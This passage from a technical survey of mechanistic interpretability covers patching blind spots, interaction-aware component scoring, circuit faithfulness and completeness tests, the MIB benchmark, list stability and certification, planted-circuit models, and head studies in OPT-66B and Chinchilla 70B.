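Rushing and Nanda found that large direct effects were rare, so they studied each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was greatest. Different neurons compensated for a removed head on different prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, they took the tokens with the strongest repair and listed the ten neurons that compensated most on each. No neuron appeared in more than 16% of these lists. An average over all tokens would make each of these neurons look minor, even if it did much of the repair on some tokens.

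The remedy takes almost no extra compute if the researcher saves the score for every prompt before averaging. A second ranking can then use a high percentile or the root mean square, which is $\sqrt{q}\,a$ for the component above. The root mean square is 0.28 for the rare head and 0.05 for the steady one, which reverses their order in the ranking by average. Rankings that emphasize extreme scores also pick up noise and chance disruptions, so high-scoring components need retesting on new prompts of the kind that activated them.

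### What patching one site at a time can't detect

A component may also have a visible effect on its own but a different one when another component changes. Kadu and colleagues worked out which differences of this kind patching can miss. Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number, $a$ or $b$, summarizes each head's output. When the researcher patches A, B recomputes its output, and in the simplest case the result lies on a line, $b = ma + c$. When the researcher patches B, A stays at its original value $a_0$. Patching one head at a time therefore visits only two lines, and the product

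$$(a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

is zero everywhere on both. Anyone can add any multiple of it to an explanation of the model without changing a single prediction about these experiments.

For example, if $a_0$ and $c$ are 0 and $m$ is 0.5, we can compare two explanations of the logit difference, $a + b$ and $a + b + 4a(b - 0.5a)$.

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | Simple sum | Sum with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
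| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The blind spot grows with the number of components. If explanations can be any polynomial of degree $d$ in the outputs of $k$ components, and all the connections are straight lines, then single patches leave this share of the independent terms undetermined:

$$1 - \frac{1 + kd}{\binom{k+d}{d}}.$$

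In a cubic polynomial, 3 of 10 terms (30.0%) can go completely undetected with two components, and 40 of 56 (71.4%) with five. If the connection passes through a normalization step of the kind analysed, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go completely undetected, and if it passes through a softmax, no polynomial term can.

To see how far this applies to real models, Kadu and colleagues recorded pairs of attention outputs in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Patching one site at a time was always at least slightly sensitive to every cubic term. But in 171 runs, the mean square of the interaction above was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together. Single patches would therefore provide only weak evidence about such an interaction, though this result doesn't show that the models contain one.

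The direct check needs four measurements. If $Y(u, v)$ is the logit difference with A set to $u$ and B set to $v$, and 0 stands for an original output, then

$$T = Y(u, v) - Y(u, 0) - Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)$$

is zero when B's effect is the same before and after the change to A. Ordinary patching supplies only the last two terms, so the check takes two extra runs for each pair of replacement values. This is the test behind the small 2.62% change reported earlier for name movers in GPT-2 small. Within a typical run, the largest single change was 17.4% of the name mover's usual effect, so a small average can hide a few larger exceptions. Kadu and colleagues also tried to avoid the extra runs by fitting a cubic formula to single patches. Its predictions of $T$ were off by 7.45 logits in the median run, compared with 0.010 for simply guessing zero.

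### Scoring sets of components

Testing every pair takes too many runs in a large model, and some interactions involve more than two components. Researchers can instead remove many random sets of components and infer from the results which components and combinations matter. The earlier example shows why this helps. Each effect in the table is the drop in the logit difference when A loses its signal.

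| Measure | Either is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of A while B works | 0 | 3 |
| Effect of A averaged over B working and not working | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction between A and B | −3 | 3 |

Averaging over random settings of the other components gives a redundant head a score well above zero. The sign of the interaction between two heads shows whether they can replace each other or depend on each other. Even in the nested case, heads A and B would each average 0.75, although they scored zero in both directions of patching.

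Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, built a method on this idea. Let $f(S)$ be the model's performance when it keeps only the components in set $S$. Any such function of $n$ components is a sum of one term for each possible set $T$:

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

The coefficient $F(T)$ measures the importance of $T$ as a combination. Computing all the coefficients exactly would take $2^n$ runs, so ProxySPEX estimates the large ones:

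1. Choose thousands of random sets, run the model with each, and record its performance.
2. Train a collection of small decision trees to predict performance from the list of components kept.
3. Calculate the coefficients $F(T)$ from the trees, which needs no further runs of the language model.
4. Keep the largest coefficients and, if it improves the predictions, refit them to the recorded results.

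A decision tree adds one component at a time, so it suits this job if important combinations usually contain smaller important ones. Butler and colleagues found that this held for more than 80% of the smaller combinations they checked, but they tested words and image patches in the input, not attention heads. In their simulations, the trees did worse when a large combination mattered but its parts didn't.

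They tested heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about US history, using 120 questions for scoring and the other 111 for testing. They separately analysed three groups of three layers, with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they measured accuracy 5,000 times, each time setting the outputs of a random set of heads to zero. Each measurement took about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU, so each group took roughly 2.5 hours. They then used the fitted coefficients to choose which heads to keep.

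At every level of pruning Butler and colleagues tried, the models pruned this way were more accurate on the test questions than those pruned using a linear model without interactions. They also beat the best of 5,000 random sets. Interactions were more important in the later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Some of that may come from the procedure, which scaled up the remaining heads in a layer to make up for the removed ones and so linked the heads to one another.

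The experiment shows that interactions help to predict which heads the model can lose, but it didn't test whether the method finds known backup heads. The method is also hard to scale up. The 5,000 sets roughly match a rule of $8n\log_2 n$ that Butler and colleagues used for input words. By the same rule, all 1,024 heads of the model would need about 82,000 sets, or 39 hours at the same speed. Removing half of all the heads at once would probably also reduce accuracy to chance, so the random sets would have to remove far fewer to be informative. For a shortlist, it seems more practical to apply the method to about 100 components, including the high scorers and those just below the cut-off. This would still miss a redundant component far down the ranking, unless a search for growing effects had found it first.

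## Testing whether a shortlist captures the behaviour

During verification, researchers patch each component on a shortlist alone, which confirms that each one matters but not that together they produce the behaviour. To test the shortlist as a whole, often called a circuit, researchers switch off everything outside it and see what the model can still do.

### Three tests of a set

Wang and colleagues defined three tests for the heads they found that perform the Mary and John task. Let $M$ be the set of all the model's components and $S$ the shortlist. $F(S)$ is the average logit difference when only the components in $S$ work normally and all others output an uninformative replacement value.

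A shortlist is faithful if it reproduces the full model's result, so $|F(M) - F(S)|$ is small. It is complete if it also reacts to damage as the full model does. For every subset $K$ of the shortlist,

$$|F(S \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should then be small. It is minimal if every component $v$ on it makes a clear difference in at least one situation, meaning that for some set $K$ of other listed components,

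$$|F(S \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(S \setminus K)|$$

is large.

The model from the earlier example now also has a head D that does nothing. The logit difference is 3 when the model has head C and at least one of heads A and B, and 0 otherwise.

| Shortlist | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | No, it gives 0 | No | No, C alone achieves nothing |
| A, C | Yes | No, without A the shortlist gives 0 and the model 3 | Yes |
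| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | Yes, A matters once B is gone |
| A, B, C, D | Yes | Yes | No, D never matters |

A simpler check on completeness is to remove the whole shortlist and see whether the model still shows the behaviour. The list of A and C would pass this check despite omitting the backup B, because nothing can replace C. The researcher would find B only by removing A and leaving C in place.

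Wang and colleagues' list of 26 heads was 87% faithful, with a logit difference 0.46 below the full model's. The list has about 67 million subsets, so they could test only some of them for completeness. Random subsets and whole groups of similar heads revealed only small gaps, but a greedy search for the worst subset found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. They also tried a shorter list without the backup heads and the heads that push toward the wrong name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it looked better on faithfulness alone, but removing groups of heads showed that it was less complete.

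Minimality also comes in several strengths. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates four of them with a toy network that has inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and six components. The network outputs the XOR of the components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component $v_1$ equals $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ both equal $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ both equal $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the output is $x_2$.

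| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the behaviour | $v_1$ to $v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No shorter list works | $v_1$ |

Removing any one component from the list $v_1, v_2, v_3$ changes the result, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together does not, so two of the three components are unnecessary. A greedy search that repeats until no single component can be removed therefore guarantees only local minimality. One greedy pass guarantees subset-minimality, meaning that no group of components can be removed either, if adding components can never make a faithful list unfaithful. This condition probably doesn't hold in language models, because adding a head that pushes the output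 toward the wrong name can move the result away from the full model's.

### Why accurate scores can produce a poor set

In the four-head example, exact noising gives C an effect of 3 and the other heads an effect of 0. C alone produces nothing, and a shortlist of two heads works only if the researcher happens to break the tie in favour of A or B. Measuring single heads more accurately wouldn't help, because these effects are already exact.

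Zhang and Wang note that scores for single components leave out interactions between components. A faithfulness test measures all of these interactions together but doesn't show which of them caused a failure.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares scoring methods by the sets they produce. Its part on circuits uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are Mary and John, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard school science questions. The private test set for the Mary and John task contains names that are not in the training data.

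MIB measures faithfulness as

$$f(S) = \frac{m(S) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ means that every component has its value from the contrast prompt. If the full model scores 3, the fully patched model −3 and the shortlist 1.5, then $f$ is 0.75.

To avoid judging a method by one arbitrary cut-off, Mueller and colleagues test lists that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections. With $S_k$ as the list that keeps a share $k$, they compute two summaries:

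$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(S_k)\, dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(S_k)|\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for lists that do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD), the score used in the earlier comparison with information flow routes, measures how far a list's behaviour is from the full model's, so 0 is best. Suppose one method's lists have $f = 0.5$ up to half of all connections and $f = 1$ beyond that, while another's have $f = 1.5$ and then 1. Both have a CMD of 0.25, but their CPRs are 0.75 and 1.25. A list's $f$ can exceed 1 if the list leaves out components that work against the right answer. CMD is therefore the better guide for someone who wants to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

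Both summaries give little weight to short lists. Lists that keep up to 1% of the connections account for only 1% of the area, while lists that keep more than half of the connections account for half of it. A researcher who plans to inspect a few dozen components should look at the individual values of $f$ for short lists.

The table shows CMD for methods that used contrast prompts. A dash means that the method took too much time or memory.

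| Method | Mary and John, GPT-2 small | Mary and John, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Colour questions, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Easy science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
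| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| The same, with integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

EAP-IG with blended inputs did best on average by both measures. Exact patching came first on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen it did far worse than the estimates that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. They also point to the interactions it leaves out.

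Lists of whole components, such as heads and neurons, did badly, partly because MIB counts including a head as including all of its outgoing connections. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026), which examined how an irrelevant number in a prompt pulls a model's answer toward it, found a similar gap in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. With faithfulness limited to between 0 and 1, EAP-IG on connections had CPRs of 0.92 to 0.97, while the corresponding scores for whole components gave 0.60 to 0.71. A list of components may still be the right starting point for inspection, but it includes many connections that the task doesn't use.

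### Combining methods

The BlackboxNLP 2025 workshop turned the benchmark into an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines existing methods in three ways. It averages the scores from edge attribution patching and the two versions of EAP-IG, uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning (the method that learns a mask over connections), and averages all four sets of scores. The results below are averages over the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the colour questions in Qwen only.

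| Method | CMD | CPR |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 1.59 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 0.04 | 1.59 |
| Edge Pruning started from EAP-IG | 0.04 | 1.75 |
| Average of all four | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Averaging the three gradient methods did not improve results overall, perhaps because they share weaknesses. Adding Edge Pruning raised CPR but did not change CMD. Mondorf and colleagues had chosen the pruning settings to do well on both measures, and a CPR of 1.83 means the lists favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model does.

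Another team resampled the training prompts and discarded connections whose scores changed sign between samples. It also reserved a fixed share of each list for connections with positive scores. On the Mary and John task in Llama 3.1 8B, these changes raised CPR from 2.08, the score for EAP-IG with blended inputs, to 2.39. But on the colour questions in the same model, CMD worsened from 0.14 to 0.45. The third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on the Mary and John task was 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, which is not far from the score of a random choice. Arad and colleagues concluded that no method was clearly best, but they didn't compare running times.

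### How much the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace the outputs of components, single connections or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to change
- whether to damage a good run or restore a bad one
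- whether to change the shortlist or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all the same choices.

Miller and colleagues retested the mechanism that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Replacing connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially, and the median rose well above 100% when they kept to the token positions in the original explanation. Using outputs from other prompts as replacements, instead of averages, lowered the score, and so did ignoring token positions. They argue that Wang and colleagues might have included different connections if they had used a different test.

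The score also depends on whether you average before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the shortlist's are 3.2 and 1. Dividing the shortlist's average by the full model's gives 93%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 80% and 200%, gives 140%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, and averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the same heads.

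An average can also hide failures on some prompts. The scores for individual Mary and John prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average, since a shortlist that overshoots on some prompts and undershoots on others may look faithful on average.

They advise choosing the replacement value according to the question. Zero ablation tests whether the shortlist includes whatever makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences tests only whether the shortlist includes whatever makes the model pick the right name, given that it outputs one. Scores from the two methods aren't comparable.

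### How much the list depends on the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the shortlist changes when the data or settings change. They first measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small by exact patching. Across prompts from the same task, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean. With edge attribution patching, which estimates these effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean. Much of the variation is therefore in the effects themselves, and the gradient estimate adds more.

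To see what this does to the final list, they ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset and compared the resulting lists with the Jaccard index,

$$J = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2|}{|S_1 \cup S_2|}.$$

Two lists of 20 connections that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The figures below are averages over three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B), but those for paraphrasing cover only two of the tasks. The error is the share of prompts on which the shortlist and the full model gave different answers.

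| What changed | Jaccard index | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

An index of 0.56 means that two lists of equal length share about 72% of their entries. New prompts produced more stable lists than resampled ones, which is odd because both should introduce sampling noise. Méloux and colleagues think the general mechanism may be fairly robust to rewording even though individual connections appear in some lists and not others.

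Changing the settings had larger effects. On the year-completion task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, six of the seven tested combinations of estimator, averaging rule and replacement value gave nearly the same error, 19% or 20%, yet the overlap with the most typical list ranged from 0.086 to complete. The lists had between 10 and 33 connections. So similar faithfulness is weak evidence that two lists describe the same mechanism. On the Mary and John task, the same model's lists had only 3 to 12 connections and errors of 69% or more, so their low overlap probably shows mainly that they were too short to work.

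Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable. Someone choosing components to inspect can use the same resamples to count how often each component makes the shortlist.

### Lists that come with guarantees

*Certified Circuits* turns these counts into a formal guarantee. The method of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) works with any procedure that produces a list:

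1. Delete each prompt from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Run the procedure on what remains and record which components it selects.
3. Repeat with 1,000 random deletions.
4. Keep a component if the procedure selects it in more than a share $\tau$ of cases, with allowance for sampling error. Reject it if the procedure leaves it out equally consistently, and otherwise make no decision.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to keep or reject then stay the same after any

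$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or substitutions of prompts. With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p = 0.6$, the guarantee covers a single change. To cover five at the same $\tau$, the researcher has to delete about 89% of the prompts each time, so the dataset must be large. By reusing intermediate results, Anani and colleagues kept the total running time to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

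Anani and colleagues applied the method to EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. The smallest lists that reached 100% accuracy on the Mary and John task kept 30% of the connections without certification and 12.9% with it. On year completion, the share fell from 4% to 1%. But the method doesn't always produce a list short enough to inspect. On Mary and John prompts that differed from those used to find the circuit, the most accurate certified list kept 48.7% of the connections. They haven't tested the method on larger language models.

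The guarantee covers only stability, so a procedure can satisfy it and still miss the same component every time. The method also drops every component it leaves undecided. In image models, many of these responded to irrelevant cues, such as the wrist behind a digital watch. In a language model, they might include a head that matters on only a few prompts, or one of two interchangeable heads. For a filter, keeping the undecided components as a second list seems safer than discarding them.

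Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the output of a network restricted to the shortlist stays within a set distance of the full network's output for every input in a continuous region. They join the two networks into one larger network and run verification software on it. The same technique can cover every replacement value that the region's inputs could produce. On a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, lists checked only on sampled inputs stayed within the set distance across the whole region in 19.2% of cases. The proven lists always did, but they averaged 15.8 neurons instead of 12.6, and finding one took about 10 minutes instead of a third of a second. Hadad and colleagues tested only small vision networks, and current verification software can't handle large language models.

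### Models with planted answers

None of these tests can directly show which components a method missed, because nobody knows the full mechanism in an ordinary model. Researchers therefore also build models whose full mechanism is known. Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows which components carry out each step. But most weights and activations in these models are zero, which makes them poor substitutes for trained networks.

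Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic models with known mechanisms. The collection has 86 of them, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary and John mechanism. Training rewards a model for reacting to patches of the planted components as the program predicts. It also penalizes any effect from a component $n$ outside the mechanism by minimizing

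$$\sum_{b,\,s} \mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M(b \mid n \leftarrow n(s))\big),$$

where $y_b$ is the right answer to prompt $b$ and $n(s)$ is the component's output on another prompt $s$. Without this term, components outside the planted mechanism often went on to influence the output.

On 16 of the Tracr-based models, ACDC, the greedy search over connections, clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components. EAP-IG was a strong competitor to ACDC, but plain edge attribution patching performed poorly.

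For MIB, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model with a known mechanism, which also performs the Mary and John task. Each method's score is how often it ranked a true connection above a false one, so random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 |
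| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

Even the best method ranked a true connection below a false one in about a fifth of comparisons. Exact patching tended to rank the true connections lower than the false ones, so misses remain even without the gradient error. These results come from only one small model, and the differences among the methods that scored between 0.71 and 0.74 are probably noise.

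A search method can also seem to miss part of a mechanism because of how the answer key was defined. Miller and colleagues re-examined a Tracr model that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. Conmy and colleagues had counted a connection that carries only token positions as part of the mechanism, and three search methods had failed to find it. Positions are the same on every prompt of equal length, so zero ablation removes this information, but substituting the value from another prompt of that length doesn't. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the replacement values that the methods used, all three recovered the mechanism perfectly.

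Tests on models with planted circuits, such as those in InterpBench, probably underestimate how often a method misses the redundant heads that ordinary training produces. These models are trained so that patching a planted component changes the output, which can't happen if a backup component takes over.

### From small models to large ones

Model size alone doesn't seem to make faithful lists harder to find, at least up to 8 billion parameters. On the Mary and John task, EAP-IG's CMD was 0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B. Task difficulty made more difference than size. On the hard science questions, the two versions of EAP-IG had CMDs of 0.22 and 0.37 in the same Llama model. Those questions come from real school tests, although the answer is still a single letter.

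Stability may carry over less well from one model to another. Méloux and colleagues found that lists varied more in the 1-billion-parameter Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and that instruction tuning made little difference to this variability. However, further training can change which connections matter. Owusu and colleagues found that, within one model, the list for low irrelevant numbers worked well for high ones, and vice versa, but short lists transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

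A good result on GPT-2 small is a reason to try a method on a larger model, but the researcher still needs to test the new shortlist there. Checking faithfulness on 128 prompt pairs takes only 384 runs, because each pair needs one normal run, one contrast run and one run with everything outside the shortlist patched. Checking completeness by testing 1,000 subsets of the shortlist on the same pairs takes 256,000 patched runs, because the researcher has to remove each subset once from the shortlist and once from the full model.

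## What importance filters have found in very large models

Researchers developed most scoring methods on small models, where they could check the scores by patching every component. Two early studies applied importance scores to models more than 500 times the size of GPT-2 small. In 2022, Bansal and colleagues used them to see how much of OPT-66B they could remove. In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues used them to find the parts of Chinchilla 70B that determine its answer to a multiple-choice question, and then tried to interpret those parts.

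### OPT-66B: how much the model can lose

Bansal and colleagues studied in-context learning in OPT-66B, the largest public model of its kind at the time. In in-context learning, a model performs a task from instructions or worked examples in the prompt, without further training. Their 14 tasks included science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, and each prompt contained zero, one or five worked examples.

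They scored each MLP layer by the fall in accuracy when they removed it, and each head by a gradient formula:

$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left| A_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_h(x)} \right|$$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output before the matrix $W_O$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the right answer. The head score is the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate for zero ablation, taken on each prompt. Because of the absolute value, a head that strongly favours wrong answers still ranks near the top, whereas an MLP layer that lowers accuracy gets a negative score and ranks at the bottom.

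The important heads were mostly in the middle layers. With zero or one example in the prompt, the model did as well or better on most tasks without any one of the first 30 MLP layers. With five examples, some early layers mattered too. On two tasks, removing one MLP layer could raise or lower accuracy by up to 20 points.

Bansal and colleagues then removed components from the bottom of each ranking, a tenth at a time. Average accuracy changed little until they had removed about 70% of the heads (15.7 billion of the model's 66 billion parameters). The model could lose fewer of its MLP layers without a large drop in accuracy, about 20% (8.5 billion parameters) when the prompt had no examples and about 10% when it had some. Removing heads and MLP layers together reduced accuracy moderately.

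| Worked examples in the prompt | Heads removed | MLP layers removed | Fall in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 20% | 5 points |
| One | 70% | 10% | 6 points |
| Five | 60% | 20% | 4 points |

Bansal and colleagues note that this simple procedure probably underestimates how much of the model can be removed, since it doesn't recompute the scores after each removal. But the procedure mainly tests the low end of the ranking, and a researcher choosing heads to interpret needs the highest-ranked heads to be correct. The remaining 30% is still about 1,380 heads, which would take 115 hours to inspect at five minutes each.

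The same heads tended to matter for different tasks, although the rankings sometimes agreed only weakly. ReCoRD, a long reading-comprehension task, had a rank correlation of 0.13 with both COPA and Winogrande, two tests of common-sense reasoning. But its top 30% of heads included 71% of COPA's top 30% and 76% of Winogrande's, compared with the 30% expected by chance. The heads outside the overlap also seem to matter. When Bansal and colleagues pruned the model using ReCoRD's ranking, accuracy on COPA and Winogrande held up until half the heads were removed, then fell sharply by 70%.

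A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks worked unevenly on new tasks. On MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, it came within one or two points of the task's own ranking. It did less well on LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. At 70% removal, the model did better on ReCoRD with the average ranking than with ReCoRD's own, which suggests that scores from a single task are fairly noisy.

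These scores don't show what the important heads do, so Bansal and colleagues tested every head on random sequences for two simple operations: finding an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copying the token that followed it. Heads that do both are called induction heads. Only a small set of heads, in the upper half of the model, were good at finding earlier occurrences, and this set overlapped with the important heads. The model kept much of its total score for this operation after the least important 20% of heads were removed, and the score fell steeply only after 40%. The total copying score fell steadily from the start, which means many unimportant heads can copy too.

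### Chinchilla 70B: which components choose the letter

Lieberum and colleagues needed a large model because the behaviour they wanted to study was absent from smaller ones. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options, Chinchilla 70B chose the right letter 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, but reached 32% when they scored it on the text of the answers instead of the letters. It seems to have had some of the knowledge but couldn't turn an answer into its letter. When the task was just to pick the option that matched a given word, again only the 70B model beat chance.

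They set aside how the model knows the facts and looked for the components that produce the right letter. Their score was direct logit attribution, a component's contribution to a word's logit in a single run, minus its average contribution to the four letters:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(c) = \frac{1}{s}\, f_c \cdot u_{\text{right}} \;-\; \frac{1}{4} \sum_{w \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \frac{1}{s}\, f_c \cdot u_w$$

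Suppose A is the right answer and a head adds 2.0 to its logit and 0.4 to each of the other three. The average across the four letters is 0.8, so the head scores 2.0 − 0.8 = 1.2. A head that adds 2.0 to all four letters scores zero. Subtracting the average therefore excludes components that only make the model answer with a letter, without favoring the right one. Lieberum and colleagues had noticed several such components while exploring the model.

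The Chinchilla study averaged the scores over 128 questions from six topics on which the model did well. Of the 5,200 heads and MLP layers at the last token, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers supplied 80% of the summed positive scores. These 45 are under 1% of the components, a far smaller share than the 30% of heads that OPT-66B needed. But they cover only one narrow step in one task, and the scores count only direct contributions.

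### Patching the 45 components

To test the 45 components together, Lieberum and colleagues ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs on a second question, which had a different right answer. They scored the patched model against the second question's answer, and it recovered most of its normal accuracy on that question.

The 45 components are therefore enough to carry the answer to the output. The test doesn't show that they compute the answer, because their saved outputs already contain the results of the earlier layers' processing of the second question. Lieberum and colleagues describe the set found by such a test as a cross-section of the mechanism, with further components on either side.

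When Lieberum and colleagues patched the 45 components one at a time, the total effects only loosely matched the direct scores. The two components with the highest direct scores had much smaller total effects. Later layers may reduce logits that are too strong, though the team didn't test this, and self-repair is another possible cause.

Lieberum and colleagues kept every component that had passed on direct score, including those with a low total effect, which may be false positives. They considered dropping these but decided against it after measuring total effects on 1,024 questions. One head, for example, had a median effect of zero but clearly mattered on some questions. Nearly all 45 components also had negative effects when the right answer was B, and nobody could explain why.

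### Sorting the heads

To interpret the 32 heads, Lieberum and colleagues looked at where each one attends from the last token. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at that position, so that attention to a token that adds little to the head's output would count for little. The heads fell into four rough groups.

| Type of head | Where it mostly attends |
|---|---|
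| Correct letter | The letter of the right answer |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally |
| Single letter | One particular letter, whatever the answer |
| Amplification | The last few tokens of the prompt |

Single-letter heads generally can't choose an answer alone, but several together might. Most of the MLP layers were also specialized, contributing strongly when one or two particular letters were right, and some worked against the right answer when it was another letter. Amplification heads are late in the network and probably strengthen information already at the end of the prompt.

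The correct-letter heads attended to the letters themselves. This ruled out one plausible mechanism, in which the model copies each letter into the text of the answer beside it, then attends to the right answer's text and reads off the letter. Each letter comes before its answer, and a token can't receive information from later tokens, so the letter's position can't contain that answer's content. Most likely, the model identifies the right answer elsewhere and uses the result to direct these heads.

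### A head with mostly indirect importance

Head 18 in layer 24 (L24 H18) was part of that earlier step. Its total effect stood out sharply from its neighbours' on the list, while its direct effect was small. Lieberum and colleagues used path patching to measure how each earlier component affected the queries of the correct-letter heads, and L24 H18 had the largest and most consistent influence. It attends from the last token to the end of the right answer's text and moves information from there to the last position, where the correct-letter heads use it to select the letter.

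Lieberum and colleagues called such heads content gatherers. Two others, L19 H51 and L26 H20, also attended to the right answer's text. They were apparently not among the original 45, because the only two heads on that list that drew much on tokens of this kind were different ones. The direct score seems to have picked out L24 H18 only because that head also wrote a little to the output. The researchers found the others only when they searched backward from the correct-letter heads.

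A correct-letter head also needs information about which letter it is attending to. Many MLP layers, mostly after layer 15, supplied this information at the letter tokens. Different heads relied on different layers, so the search didn't yield a short list of layers for this part of the mechanism.

### An explanation that held only in part

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what a correct-letter head matches when it compares its query with the keys of the four letters. They split each query $q$ and key $k$ into an average over many prompts ($q_\mu$, $k_\mu$) and a part specific to the prompt ($q_\delta$, $k_\delta$):

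$$q \cdot k = q \cdot k_\mu + q_\mu \cdot k_\delta + q_\delta \cdot k_\delta$$

The first term is the same for all four letters, so it can't favour one over another. Only the last term contained much information about the right answer. Although each head has 128 dimensions, three captured roughly 65% to 80% of the variation in the specific parts, and a version of the heads that used only those three worked as well as the full one. In the head with the largest direct effect, L40 H62, the keys formed four clusters arranged as a tetrahedron, one for each letter. The queries pointed toward the cluster for the right answer, though less cleanly.

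One interpretation is that these dimensions encode position in a list, so that a query for "second item" matches the key of the second letter. If so, the heads should work with other labels too. Lieberum and colleagues changed the prompts to find out:

- Changing the punctuation between answers, or removing the introductory sentence, made little difference.
- With random letters such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
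- With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct-letter heads didn't seem to help.

The queries and keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were shorter, which makes the attention less selective. The heads probably combine general information about position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D. Chinchilla's training data may also have contained few lists with random labels. Largely the same components were responsible on the synthetic questions that asked for a matching word, where the labels were the usual letters.

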